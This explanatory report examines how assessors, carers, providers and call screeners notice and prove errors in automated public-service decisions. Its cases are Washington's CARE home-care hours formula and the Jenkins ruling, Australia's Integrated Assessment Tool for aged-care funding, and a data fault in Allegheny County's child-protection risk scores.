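# How frontline assessors, service providers and carers detect errors in automated public services

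## What automated decisions in public services are, and who sees their results first

In an automated public-service decision, software produces the score, classification, debt, payment or text that settles what a person gets or owes. The software may apply fixed rules, a statistical model or artificial intelligence, and much of it is simple and fairly old. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the Netherlands a computer decided 77 percent of child benefit applications in 2014 and decides about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a 2021 survey of American child protection, which found that 26 states had considered predictive software and 11 were using it. *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* (Davy) compares two well-known Australian disputes, one over the Integrated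 Assessment Tool, which sets older people's home-care funding, and the other over Robodebt, the automated recovery of supposed welfare debts.

Several people besides the person concerned deal with the result of an automated decision. A frontline worker is a public or contracted employee who deals directly with service users. An assessor is a frontline worker who examines someone's needs and enters the findings into the system. A provider, such as a home-care company, delivers the service after the decision. A carer is a relative or friend who looks after the person, usually without pay. Any of them may notice a wrong result before the agency does, and what they can notice depends a good deal on their place in the process.

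### One decision, from the interview to the care

Washington State is a good example because it publishes how it calculates hours of help at home. Its Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS) pays for this help under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, and works out the hours with a program called Comprehensive Assessment Reporting Evaluation (CARE). A hypothetical applicant might be a woman with a complex medical condition whose daughter does some of the housework.

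An assessor visits the woman and interviews her, using a program that has 60 screens, according to ADvancing States, an association of state agencies for ageing and disability. For each task, such as bathing or cooking, the assessor enters how much help she needs and whether relatives already give some of it. If they do part of the task, the assessor has to choose one of four bands, from less than a quarter of the time to more than three-quarters, under *WAC 388-106-0010* in the state's regulations, the Washington Administrative Code. At this point the assessor sees the woman, her bathroom and the screen. The daughter, if she is there, sees her mother and hears the questions, but she may never learn which band the assessor picked. The department sees only the entries, and no provider has met the woman yet.

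The program then places her in one of 17 groups, each with its own number of base hours a month, under the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 388-106-0125*. With a complex condition, a cognitive score below 4 and a score of 20 for daily activities such as dressing and eating, she gets 158 hours. If her daily activities score were 17, she would get 115. The cutoff is between 17 and 18, so a one-point difference there changes her base hours by 43 a month, which nobody could predict from watching her move.

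The next step deducts hours for family help, using a formula that the Washington State Legislature publishes. Suppose the woman needs help with ten tasks. Nobody covers seven of them, so each counts as 1. Her daughter covers cooking, housework and shopping between a quarter and half of the time, so each counts as 0.2. The average is (7 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.76. The formula then adds back a third of the difference between this average and 1, which gives 0.76 + (1 − 0.76) / 3 = 0.84. Multiplying the 158 hours by 0.84 leaves about 133. A few circumstances add hours, such as eight for a home without laundry facilities.

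Those 133 hours are a maximum, within which the department draws up a plan of care that takes into account cost, health and safety, and the limits of the programme. The Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 388-106-0050* requires the department to send a Planned Action Notice and a new service summary if it later modifies the assessment. The woman and her daughter now have the number of hours on paper. The department's managers see her as one record among thousands, while the assessor has the number and also remembers meeting her.

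Care then begins, provided by a home-care agency, an individual worker or both. The Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 246-335-440* allows an agency under contract to use the CARE assessment details and service summary as its own plan of care. Its staff can therefore compare the assessor's findings with the person they meet when they arrive. The daughter also makes this comparison, on the evenings and weekends when neither the department nor the agency has anyone in the house.

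### From the official's desk to the designer's

The assessor in this example has much less freedom than welfare officials once had. *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980), gives the standard account of that freedom. His street-level bureaucrats are teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over benefits and punishments. Lipsky argued that their decisions, routines and shortcuts add up to the policy that citizens actually meet, whatever the legislature wrote. He thought this discretion would be hard to remove, because many situations are too complicated for what he called "programmatic formats" and people expect an official to respond to the human being in front of them. He also argued that huge caseloads push these workers towards mass processing, and at worst towards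 favouritism and stereotyping.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how computers changed such work in the Netherlands, with student grants as one of two cases. Officials once judged each student individually, sometimes badly. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department turned down students he saw arriving by car. From the mid-1960s computers stored the data and printed the letters. By the early 1980s the official could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and after 1986 staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. Bovens and Zouridis call an agency at this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, staff no longer type in the forms. Applicants enter their own data or the data come from another agency's database, and an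 official looks at the case only if someone complains or objects.

Discretion survived all this, but it moved to the people who turn the statute into software and must decide what a vague term means. Bovens and Zouridis regard these designers as the new street-level bureaucrats, but Zouridis and colleagues point out that they "never see an individual case". The old grants officer could be unfair, but he often knew the student. A designer's mistake can affect thousands of people, and the first person to look at the result may well be the one who receives it. Mistakes can also pass from one agency to another. The Dutch child benefit agency takes its data from the municipal register and passes its decisions to another body, which prepares a means-tested supplement, so a wrong entry at the town hall could show up two agencies later.

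Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. Most of the errors in that research occurred where the system gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily, which is roughly the position of a home-care assessor.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their thesis to agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and they left open whether nursing, teaching or policing would change in the same way. Home-care assessment and child protection seem to fall between the two groups. After two years of ethnography at a child welfare agency, Saxena and Guha reported that caseworkers still collected the information about families and fed it to the algorithms, then did extra "repair work" when the algorithms disrupted the handling of cases. Such workers no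 longer make the whole decision but still see the person it affects, so they could plausibly notice errors early.

### Four sources of error

A result can go wrong in at least four places:

- Wrong input: an assessor miscodes an answer from the interview, which the Washington Administrative Code lists among the reasons for modifying an assessment.
- Wrong code: the designers of the Dutch student grants system translated the scheme for travel expenses into an algorithm whose reading of the law the administrative court rejected.
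- A badly chosen rule: under the automated Dutch system of traffic fines, a speeding driver owed the full fixed sum even if he could prove that a traffic sign was missing.
- A rule without legal basis: DSHS cut the care hours of people who lived with their paid carers by 15 percent, contrary to federal law.

These categories can overlap. One could describe the travel-expenses algorithm as faulty code or as a rule that its designers made up without authority, depending on how much discretion the statute gave them.

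These sources of error differ in how they can be shown. A wrong input or a coding mistake produces a result that breaks the system's own rule, so anyone who has the facts and the rule can show the error by redoing the calculation. When the rule itself is badly chosen, the calculation is correct but the person may still not get enough help to wash. Many disputes arise from this difference. For example, a carer complains that her mother cannot manage on the hours of care she was given, and the agency checks the calculation, finds it correct and replies that there is no error. Both may be telling the truth, because the carer is describing what her mother needs and the agency is describing whether the rule was followed.

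In Washington, DSHS reasoned that live-in carers cook, clean and shop for themselves anyway, so the state should not pay for all of that time. It used the CARE formula to apply the 15 percent cut to everyone with a live-in carer, and no evidence about a particular household could reverse it. In *Jenkins v. DSHS*, Justice Johnson (2007), writing for the Washington Supreme Court, accepted that the department could use CARE to classify people and set their hours, but held that it could not reduce those hours for a reason other than the person's actual need. The software had applied the regulation correctly, but the regulation broke the federal requirement that Medicaid recipients with comparable needs receive comparable services.

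However, a rule can be lawful even if it fits some people badly, so an assessor may correctly identify a need that the agency has no duty to meet. DSHS relied on *Weinberger v. Salfi*, in which the US Supreme Court accepted that policymakers may consider how difficult individual decisions would be to administer when they choose a broad rule. Johnson distinguished that case because it concerned people trying to qualify for a benefit, whereas the three claimants in Washington already qualified and the state had chosen to assess such people individually.

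### Why averages hide the single case

DSHS had some evidence for its 15 percent cut in a time study, which found that live-in carers spent between 33 and 42 percent of their time on household tasks. Johnson noted that neither the study nor the department explained how 15 percent followed from this, and that the study did not separate clinically complex clients from the rest. An average across all live-in carers could be accurate and still not reflect the work of caring for someone like Tommye Myers, a claimant who was on dialysis three times a week and had insulin-dependent diabetes. Her son John, her paid carer, estimated that her needs added eight hours a month of shopping, 45 of meals and 100 of housekeeping to what he did for the family.

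The same thing happens when an agency monitors a system already in use. Suppose a software change takes 40 hours a month from two people in a hundred, and the average award is 120 hours. The average falls by 0.8 hours, well under one percent, which a manager would reasonably attribute to ordinary variation. A worker who visits one of those two people finds a third of the care gone. If the fault also gives some people too many hours, the average may not change. Many managers are not looking for such errors anyway, since management in system-level bureaucracies, Zouridis and colleagues write, checks only the quantity of production.

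The two views clashed in *Jenkins*, where the department argued that federal law required parity between groups of recipients and the court held that it required parity between individuals. But John Myers, who knew how long his mother's meals took, could not tell from her case alone how many other households had been wrongly assessed under the rule. To detect a systemic error, meaning a fault in data, code, rules or legal basis that produces wrong results in many cases, someone has to put the cases together.

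### Noticing, proving and acknowledging

Someone notices an error when a result looks wrong to them. Proving it requires evidence that the result is wrong and, for a systemic error, that the cause affects more than one case. Official acknowledgement comes when a body with the power to give it accepts the fault, in a judgment, an amended rule or a repayment. Calling a carer or an assessor the "first detector" of an error means only that they noticed it first. They may have been wrong about the cause or had an interest in the outcome. Linda Green, the paid carer who lived with the claimant Venetta Gasper, estimated in 2004 that she worked more than the 184 hours a month that Gasper's assessment had set. She knew the work first-hand, but she also stood to lose pay from the cut.

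Washington's rule dated from 2003. The three claimants lost their administrative hearings but won in the trial courts, and in May 2007 the state's Supreme Court invalidated the automatic cut. DSHS then amended the regulation, at first through an emergency order. Washington DSHS's *Emergency Rules* and Washington DSHS's *Permanent Rules* (2008) both give compliance with the court's decision as the purpose. That purpose acknowledges the judgment without saying that carers like Green had been right about the hours.

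Carers waited longer for their lost pay. About 22,000 of them sued for it, and in April 2014, eleven years after the rule began, the Supreme Court narrowly upheld a $57 million verdict in their favour (Associated Press, 2014). The court threw out a further $39 million in interest.

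## How an assessor recognises a wrong result: Australia's home-care assessment tool

Australia also uses software to turn an interview into a home-care budget. Its federal programme, Support at Home, has paid for older people's care at home since 1 November 2025. For most of the programme's first year, the public rules left out some of the formula, so an assessor who doubted a result could redo only part of the calculation, whereas an assessor in Washington can look up the formula and redo all of it.

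Assessors enter a person's answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), and a classification algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels. When the programme began, these ranged from A$10,731 a year at Level 1 to A$78,106 at Level 8, according to Trilogy Care's *Support at Home classifications 1-8*. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority for funding. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors have no legal power to replace either result. If a level looks wrong, the most useful thing they can do is therefore to work out why.

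### From the interview to the funding level

Officials told a Senate inquiry that an assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs and that about 24 percent of assessments are done by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. HelloCare (2025) reports that assessors typically have a background in nursing or allied health, although staff without clinical training can carry out the simpler assessments for home support.

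The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* describes what assessors do on screen. After recording the person's consent, the assessor can start with a blank form or fill it with answers from triage or an earlier screening or assessment. The assessor then works through pages on topics such as medical conditions, daily function, cognition and safety at home, and can list at most ten health conditions. Some answers open further questions, and some open a validated instrument, which is a standard test or questionnaire that researchers have checked to see whether it measures what it is supposed to. The IAT contains 11 of these, including tests of memory and mobility, and the assessor uses those that suit the person's situation. At the foot of each page, the assessor ticks a box to confirm that the information is correct. The algorithm's result appears only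 after the assessor has finalised the form.

An invented client, Mrs Hale, can show how this works. She is 81, has Parkinson's disease and lives with her husband. Last year an assessor recorded that she could walk without help, but since then she has had several falls, and now her husband gets her out of bed, showers her and cooks. A new assessor visits, fills the form with last year's answers and changes the ones that are out of date. He enters Parkinson's as her main condition and records that she needs help with washing and dressing and that her husband gives it. Her answers about memory lead to a cognitive test, in which she does fairly well. In a free-text box he adds that Mr Hale will have heart surgery in six weeks and won't be able to lift anything for months. He finalises the form and the screen shows Level 3, worth A$21,966 a year. After two hours in the house he had expected Level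 5, worth A$39,697. (The dollar amounts are real, but the levels are part of the example, and the actual tool might place such a person elsewhere.)

Between the last tick and the result, the algorithm considers a person's needs at three levels, according to talking points from October 2025 that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing later released under freedom of information. It starts with functional ability, meaning what Mrs Hale can do for herself. Then it takes into account how far her needs are already met, so her husband's help may lower her level, much as the daughter's housework lowered the hours in the Washington example. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

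The algorithm doesn't use anything the assessor typed about the operation. Officials told the Senate inquiry that feeding free text into the algorithm was not practical, but that the notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards, The Medical Republic reports. Senator David Pocock asked how important the notes could be if they had no bearing on the level of care or the priority. They have some use, since a good plan could move some of Mrs Hale's help to the weeks after the surgery. But the plan has to fit the budget, which the algorithm set without information about the operation, the assessor's main concern.

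### How much of the formula is public

Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 gives the criteria for each funding level. On 19 October 2025, less than a fortnight before the launch, an official in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing wrote to colleagues that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official explained that the Rules set out how functional ability and met needs count, but did not include the regression equations for the compounding factors. The department had done the same, the official added, with the algorithm used to fund residential care. A regression equation multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. It might, for example, add four points for recent falls and two for poor eyesight, because those weights fitted the data best. An assessor who had the Rules but not the weights could check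 part of Mrs Hale's result and would have to trust the rest.

On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce results, according to EconoTimes. Reproducing results is the right test, because if an expert can apply the published formula to Mrs Hale's coded answers and get Level 3, anyone can check whether the software follows its own rules. A description of the general approach would not make that check possible.

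The department objects when people call the tool artificial intelligence. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* quotes its reply to a reporter that it was "not aware of AI being used" in the assessments. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the federal audit office (ANAO), also describes a "rules-based algorithm". The distinction helps somewhat in detecting errors, because fixed rules should give the same level every time someone enters the same answers. A fault in them will therefore recur in every similar case, and investigators can reproduce it. However, fixed rules can still be secret or badly chosen.

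### What makes a level look wrong

Assessors mostly notice a wrong level because it doesn't match the needs of the person they are assessing. They have watched the person get out of a chair, and they have usually met enough people with similar problems to have some idea of what help is needed. Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reports that assessors say the IAT "handcuffs" their professional judgement. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports complaints from providers and clients that in some cases the tool refuses care to people who clearly need it.

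These accounts deserve weight because they come from people who met the clients, but an assessor's expectation can be wrong too. The department's Greg Pugh told the Senate inquiry that under the old system people with similar clinical needs often got very different packages, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved 20 to 25 percent of packages at the top level nationally, and as many as 60 percent in some jurisdictions. An assessor from one of those jurisdictions might find the new levels low because the old ones were high. At the same hearing officials could not say how often the staff who sign off assessments had challenged a result, so there was no official count to compare with the anecdotes. In a single case, an assessor's objection is more convincing if it names the need that the budget will not cover, because someone else can check a claim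 such as "She needs two people to lift her and Level 3 pays for one".

A lower level after the person has got worse is a better sign, because the assessor can compare the result with that person's earlier level instead of relying on a sense of what is normal. The Medical Republic reported that, from the start of the programme, providers and clients warned that the IAT was giving lower levels to people who had applied for more care as their conditions deteriorated. The department did not reassess existing clients when it moved them to Support at Home, so the new algorithm would have first assessed many of them when they asked for more help. In the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a carer describes a partner who has a brain tumour and relies on physiotherapy to keep standing and walking. The partner was on Level 3 of four under the old system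 and on Level 3 of eight after reassessment, which the carer called "a fraction of the support".

This is one family's story. The level numbers belong to different scales, so the assessor has to compare dollars or hours of care. Even a real drop in dollars may not be an error, because the earlier award may have been too generous, as the department believes many were, or a relative may now be doing more. If the assessor can rule out both, and the person's abilities have plainly declined, a sound formula would be unlikely to give less.

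Different results for similar clients should worry the department more than anyone, because it justifies the tool by its consistency. An assessor might visit two women who need the same help with washing, dressing and walking, and see one get Level 3 and the other Level 5. This does not prove a fault, because one may have a husband who does half the work, or a compounding factor that the assessor did not think important. The algorithm also uses the care approvals a person already has, so the women could differ in a way that has nothing to do with the interview. But if the rules are fixed, some difference in the data must explain the different levels, and if nobody can find one that matters to the women's care, the result is worth reporting. Two people with very different needs may also get the same level because the difference between them was recorded only in the free text.

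The last sign concerns the wait for care, and people with motor neurone disease have done most to draw attention to it. The disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, so people gradually lose the ability to move, speak, swallow and breathe, and most die within a few years. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) reports hundreds of complaints and concerns about the IAT from assessors, families and advocacy organisations. MND Australia's chief executive, Clare Sullivan, wanted the Ombudsman to examine the algorithm itself as well as the complaints. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that one family told the Ombudsman their mother, who had a progressive neurological illness and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Someone whose muscles weaken every month may need quite different care by the end of such a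 wait, so even a level that was right at the interview could be far too low when the money arrives.

A long wait alone does not show that the priority algorithm has gone wrong. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, so some long waits are unavoidable. An assessor can instead look at the order in which people get help. If a person with a fast-moving illness waits as long as someone whose arthritis has barely changed in five years, the algorithm is probably giving too little weight to how quickly needs will grow. In June 2026 new rules gave people with motor neurone disease priority access, Aged Care Insite reports. Because the change applies to everyone with that diagnosis, it suggests that the government did not blame careless data entry. Faster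 access does not correct a funding level that is too low, and a person with an equally aggressive but less well-known illness may still have to wait.

### What the trials tested

These signs would be easier to interpret if someone had checked the algorithm's levels against the care people turned out to need. The department did a lot of testing, but mostly to answer other questions.

Work on the IAT began in 2020, and in February 2021 a royal commission into aged care recommended a single assessment process. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small "living lab", in which assessors tried the tool on actors who played older people. Assessors could still override the result at that stage, and said in the trials that they valued the free-text boxes. A three-month national trial with real clients began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments.

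The consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed the trial data, in a report that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing later released under freedom of information. Taylor Fry considered whether the data were complete, whether the instruments measured what they should and gave the same result on repeated use, and whether the sample was biased towards people with high or low needs. It did not review the model that the department built from the data. It mainly assessed whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. Taylor Fry considered it prudent to run such a system for a period before using it to set funding. Whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker was outside the review's scope, and Taylor Fry urged the department not to rely solely on its opinion.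 The review is therefore not evidence of how well the tool has worked since November 2025, when assessors lost the power to change a level.

Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Assessors had used two incontinence scales and a depression scale with fewer than 3 percent of the 22,002 participants, or fewer than about 660 people for each scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for these scales. But assessors also used the cognitive tests very little in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were. Far fewer than 22,002 records can therefore be used to study how severe incontinence or dementia affects someone's needs. The trial probably included very few people with motor neurone disease, since it is rare.

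In October 2025, the department prepared answers to expected questions for its assessment organisations. One question was how anyone would know that the algorithm gave the correct outcome. The suggested answer began with the 22,000 assessments. The department can use these to learn how older people answer the questions and to help it treat similar answers alike. But it can't work out how much care a set of answers should attract without also knowing how much care those people needed. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* makes this criticism in detail. The best method would be to assess many people, record the services they then received and see which services led to good outcomes. According to the article, no public evidence shows that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support each set of answers called for. If their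 estimates were too low for, say, people with dementia, the algorithm would consistently repeat the mistake.

According to the same article, each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate, and the errors compound. If, for illustration, each instrument gave the right score 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 scores would be right for only about 57 percent of people (0.95^11). This exaggerates the problem, because an assessor rarely uses all 11 instruments, and many small scoring errors would not change a person's level. With three instruments, the figure is 86 percent. Neighbouring levels differ by about 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year, according to the article.

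According to EconoTimes, the department told the Ombudsman that, after the 2023 trial, more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Rintoul reported in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials had acknowledged there was no consultation on the final algorithm. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

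### Telling a wrong entry from a wrong rule

The government usually responds to complaints about the IAT by saying that the result depends on what assessors enter. The Minister for Aged Care, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first", according to The Weekly Source (2026). Pugh told the Senate inquiry that the tool was "only as strong as the information entered into it". Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the output could be entirely wrong even when an assessor's input was right, The Medical Republic reported.

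The government's reply has some merit. The 2023 trial showed that assessors can leave out an important test on a large scale, and the screen shows no obvious gap when a test was never opened. Answers from an earlier assessment can stay in the form after they stop being true. An assessor on the phone cannot see that the person is holding on to the kitchen bench. According to Social Mag, the Ombudsman also criticised the checks on assessors' qualifications, although that reflects on the department as much as on the assessors. But the fact that bad entries produce bad levels does not show that the tool gives the right level when the entries are good, which is what Ryan was disputing.

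To find out which kind of error has occurred, an assessor can start by checking the entries. An entry is wrong if it departs from the facts or from the instructions for recording them. Mrs Hale's assessor would therefore go back through her form with her husband, her doctor's letter and the current edition of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User guide* (2026). Suppose he finds that last year's answer about walking without help is still there. He corrects it, the algorithm runs again and the screen shows Level 5. This was an input error, and under the department's procedure the official who signed off the decision must request a correction within 42 days. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes a way to edit completed assessments that the department was also introducing in August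 2026.

When every answer is correct, the next step is to apply the published rules by hand. If they lead to Level 5 and the software shows Level 3, the programmers have made a mistake, and everyone with the same answers has probably received the wrong level too. But because the regression equations were missing, an assessor who arrived at a different level could not tell whether the software was faulty or the compounding factors explained the difference.

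If the calculation is also correct, the rule itself comes under suspicion. One way to examine it is to change a single answer in a test copy of the software and see what happens. If Mrs Hale moves from Level 3 to Level 5 as soon as the form no longer shows her husband's help, then the rule about met needs accounts for the whole gap. That rule may be quite reasonable for a healthy husband. Mr Hale is about to have heart surgery, and the assessor recorded this in the only place he could, where it had no effect. (The example assumes that no coded answer covers an operation in the near future.)

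A sensible way to tell an input error from a rule error is to ask whether a careful assessor who followed the guide could have entered anything truthful that would have led to the right level. If so, the fault was in the entry. Mrs Hale's assessor had no such option, so the fault was in the rule or the design of the form, even though the department could correctly say that the algorithm never received the information. He could get her Level 5 by falsely recording that her husband gives no help, and some assessors might be tempted to do so. Her budget would then be adequate, but the department's data would contain one fewer sign that the rule needed changing.

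To test whether the rule is wrong for a whole group, experienced clinicians could assess people whose entries have been checked, without knowing the algorithm's result. If the clinicians agreed with one another and regularly gave higher results than the algorithm for people with dementia, for example, the weights for dementia would be the likely cause. If the clinicians disagreed among themselves, that would support the department's point about human inconsistency. *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, in Orange City Life, reports that the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, called many of the algorithm's outcomes inappropriate. But his investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often people received a wrong one. The Aged Care Guide reports that the department's own reviews had changed or set aside 132 decisions by early June 2026, but that figure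 does not show how many involved wrong entries and how many involved wrong rules.

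## How often workers catch wrong scores: field data and experiments

Mrs Hale's assessor was right to doubt her Level 3 because the example was set up that way. Real assessors may be right or wrong when they doubt a level, and Australian officials could not say how often staff had challenged one or how often they had good reason to. To measure how often workers catch errors, a researcher has to know which results were wrong, without relying on the workers' opinion, and what the workers did with each result. Agencies rarely have both. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania got something close to both by accident, when a software fault gave its child-protection staff wrong risk scores for well over a year.

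### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of wrong results that workers flag as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct results that they flag as wrong. We need both rates to judge how well workers detect errors, because a worker who flagged every result would have a perfect detection rate without distinguishing wrong results from correct ones.

Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 results are wrong. Workers flag 30 of the wrong ones, but they also flag 95 of the 950 correct ones.

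| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct results | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The workers flag 30 of the 50 wrong results, a detection rate of 60 percent, and 95 of the 950 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Only 30 of their 125 flags, or 24 percent, are right, even though the workers seem fairly good at their job. Correct results outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so flagging 10 percent of the correct results produces more flags than catching 60 percent of the wrong ones.

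A manager who treated every flag as a proven error would therefore change 95 correct results in order to fix 30 wrong ones. The flags are still useful for deciding which results to check. About 24 percent of flagged results would turn out to be wrong, compared with 5 percent of results picked at random, so the same effort would find nearly five times as many errors. Checkers can confirm an error only by going back to the documents or redoing the calculation. If they checked only flagged results, they would miss the 20 errors among the 875 results that nobody flagged.

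The share of flags that are right also depends on how common errors are. If only 10 results in 1,000 were wrong, the same workers would flag 6 of them and 99 correct results, so fewer than 6 percent of their flags would be right. If a bad software update made 200 results wrong, they would flag 120 of those and 80 correct results, so 60 percent of their flags would be right, even though the workers were no better at spotting errors. An agency used to false alarms could easily keep dismissing staff objections after the update, when most of them are justified.

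### How the fault in Allegheny County worked

When a teacher or relative calls Allegheny County's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether the county should investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, both have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a statistical model that uses county records about everyone connected with the call. The records include earlier child-welfare cases, criminal justice and mental health records and, in the first version, public benefits.

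That first version had two models. One estimated how likely the county was to place the child outside the home within two years, and the other estimated how likely someone was to report the child again. Each model scored every child from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score across both models and all the children. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in", which meant the county would investigate unless a supervisor approved an exception.

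De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the county's databases sometimes returned a zero when the software looked up the history of a family that did have a record. The model could then score a parent with several earlier cases as if they had none. The county eventually discovered the fault and told the researchers, who thanked it for its openness and remarked that such faults are common but not often disclosed.

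To find the wrong scores, the researchers recalculated each call's score from the correct records and compared it with the one shown on the screen. Some mismatches were not errors, because the facts of a case can change after the call, for example if the county comes to suspect a different adult. The researchers thought such changes affected the score less than the false zeros did.

They then narrowed the data to calls on which staff had a choice. They left out the 7.5 percent of calls without a score, calls about families already under investigation, and calls that the county has to investigate by law, such as those about bodily injury and sexual abuse. This left 11,802 calls between August 2016 and December 2017. For comparison, they used calls from the 19 months before the tool arrived.

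The second *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), published two years later, is a fuller analysis by the same researchers with slightly different data. In that data, the score on the screen matched the recalculated one in only 2,458 of 10,946 calls, or 22 percent. It was too low in 5,836 and too high in 2,652. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly off, and a 12 in place of a 13 would hardly matter. The missing mandatory labels were more serious. By the recalculated scores, 2,849 calls should have had one, but the screen did not show it in 1,958 of them, more than two-thirds.

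### What the screeners did with wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked whether the tool had changed screeners' decisions, because screeners who ignored it could not have been misled by it. The county investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after the tool arrived, probably because it had the staff for about that many. But among calls whose recalculated scores qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

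The main test compared calls that had the same score on the screen but different recalculated scores. The staff treated these calls differently, so they were not simply following the screen. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, and only about 30 percent of the others. The results of the investigations suggest that this was sensible. After investigating, the county accepted families for services, such as help to reduce risks at home, in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the other cases in that range.

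The missing labels also seem to have done little harm. Among calls that should have had a label, staff investigated roughly the same share whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The evidence is much weaker for scores that were too high. Except at the very top of the scale, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff treated these calls differently from calls with a correct score. At the top, staff investigated 66 percent of all calls that showed the mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those that showed it by mistake. The researchers took this as a sign that staff could recognise a mistaken label.

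The two rates make this result look less impressive. Suppose that closing a call in spite of the label counts as flagging the label as wrong. The staff closed 43 percent of the calls with a mistaken label, so that is the detection rate. They closed 34 percent of all labelled calls, and since mistaken labels were rare, the figure for correct labels must have been close to 34 percent too. That is the false-alarm rate. In other words, the staff overrode correct labels almost as often as mistaken ones. The fuller analysis contains just 41 calls with a mistaken label, and if the first had a similar number, a gap of nine percentage points could easily be chance. (The false-alarm rate is also somewhat unfair to the staff, who may have had a good reason to close a call even though the label was correct.)

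In these 41 calls, Fogliato and colleagues found a hint of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. This bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot relies on cockpit alerts and stops scanning the instruments. It can also lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a mistaken recommendation, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary test. The Allegheny staff largely avoided errors of omission. But they appeared more likely to investigate a family when the screen wrongly showed the mandatory label, and those investigations appeared less likely to lead to services. Neither difference met the researchers' standard for statistical significance.

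This asymmetry has two plausible explanations. When a score was too low, the evidence against it was often a record that the screener could open and read, whereas when a score was too high, she might have to notice that nothing in the file justified it. Overriding a high score also took more effort. Nobody needed special permission to investigate a family with a score of 6, but a supervisor had to approve an exception and write down the reasons before a call with the mandatory label could be closed.

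### What the Allegheny study cannot show

The data contain only the screeners' decisions, and nobody asked the screeners whether they thought a score was wrong. One screener might see a score of 12, read the family's long history, conclude that the software has made a mistake and recommend an investigation. Another might make the same recommendation based on the history and hardly glance at the score. Both have protected the child, but only the first has detected an error. The overall change in decisions after August 2016 shows that staff did not ignore the tool entirely, but it does not show how many of them acted like the first screener on any given call.

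This matters for systemic errors because the fault continued while staff worked around it. Neither paper reports that the screeners discovered it. The screen showed only the score, not the facts behind it, so a screener who disagreed with a 12 couldn't see that the software had counted three earlier cases as none. A mistake in an AI-written case note is at least visible in the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but they also worried that people might trust the displayed summary and stop opening the original records.

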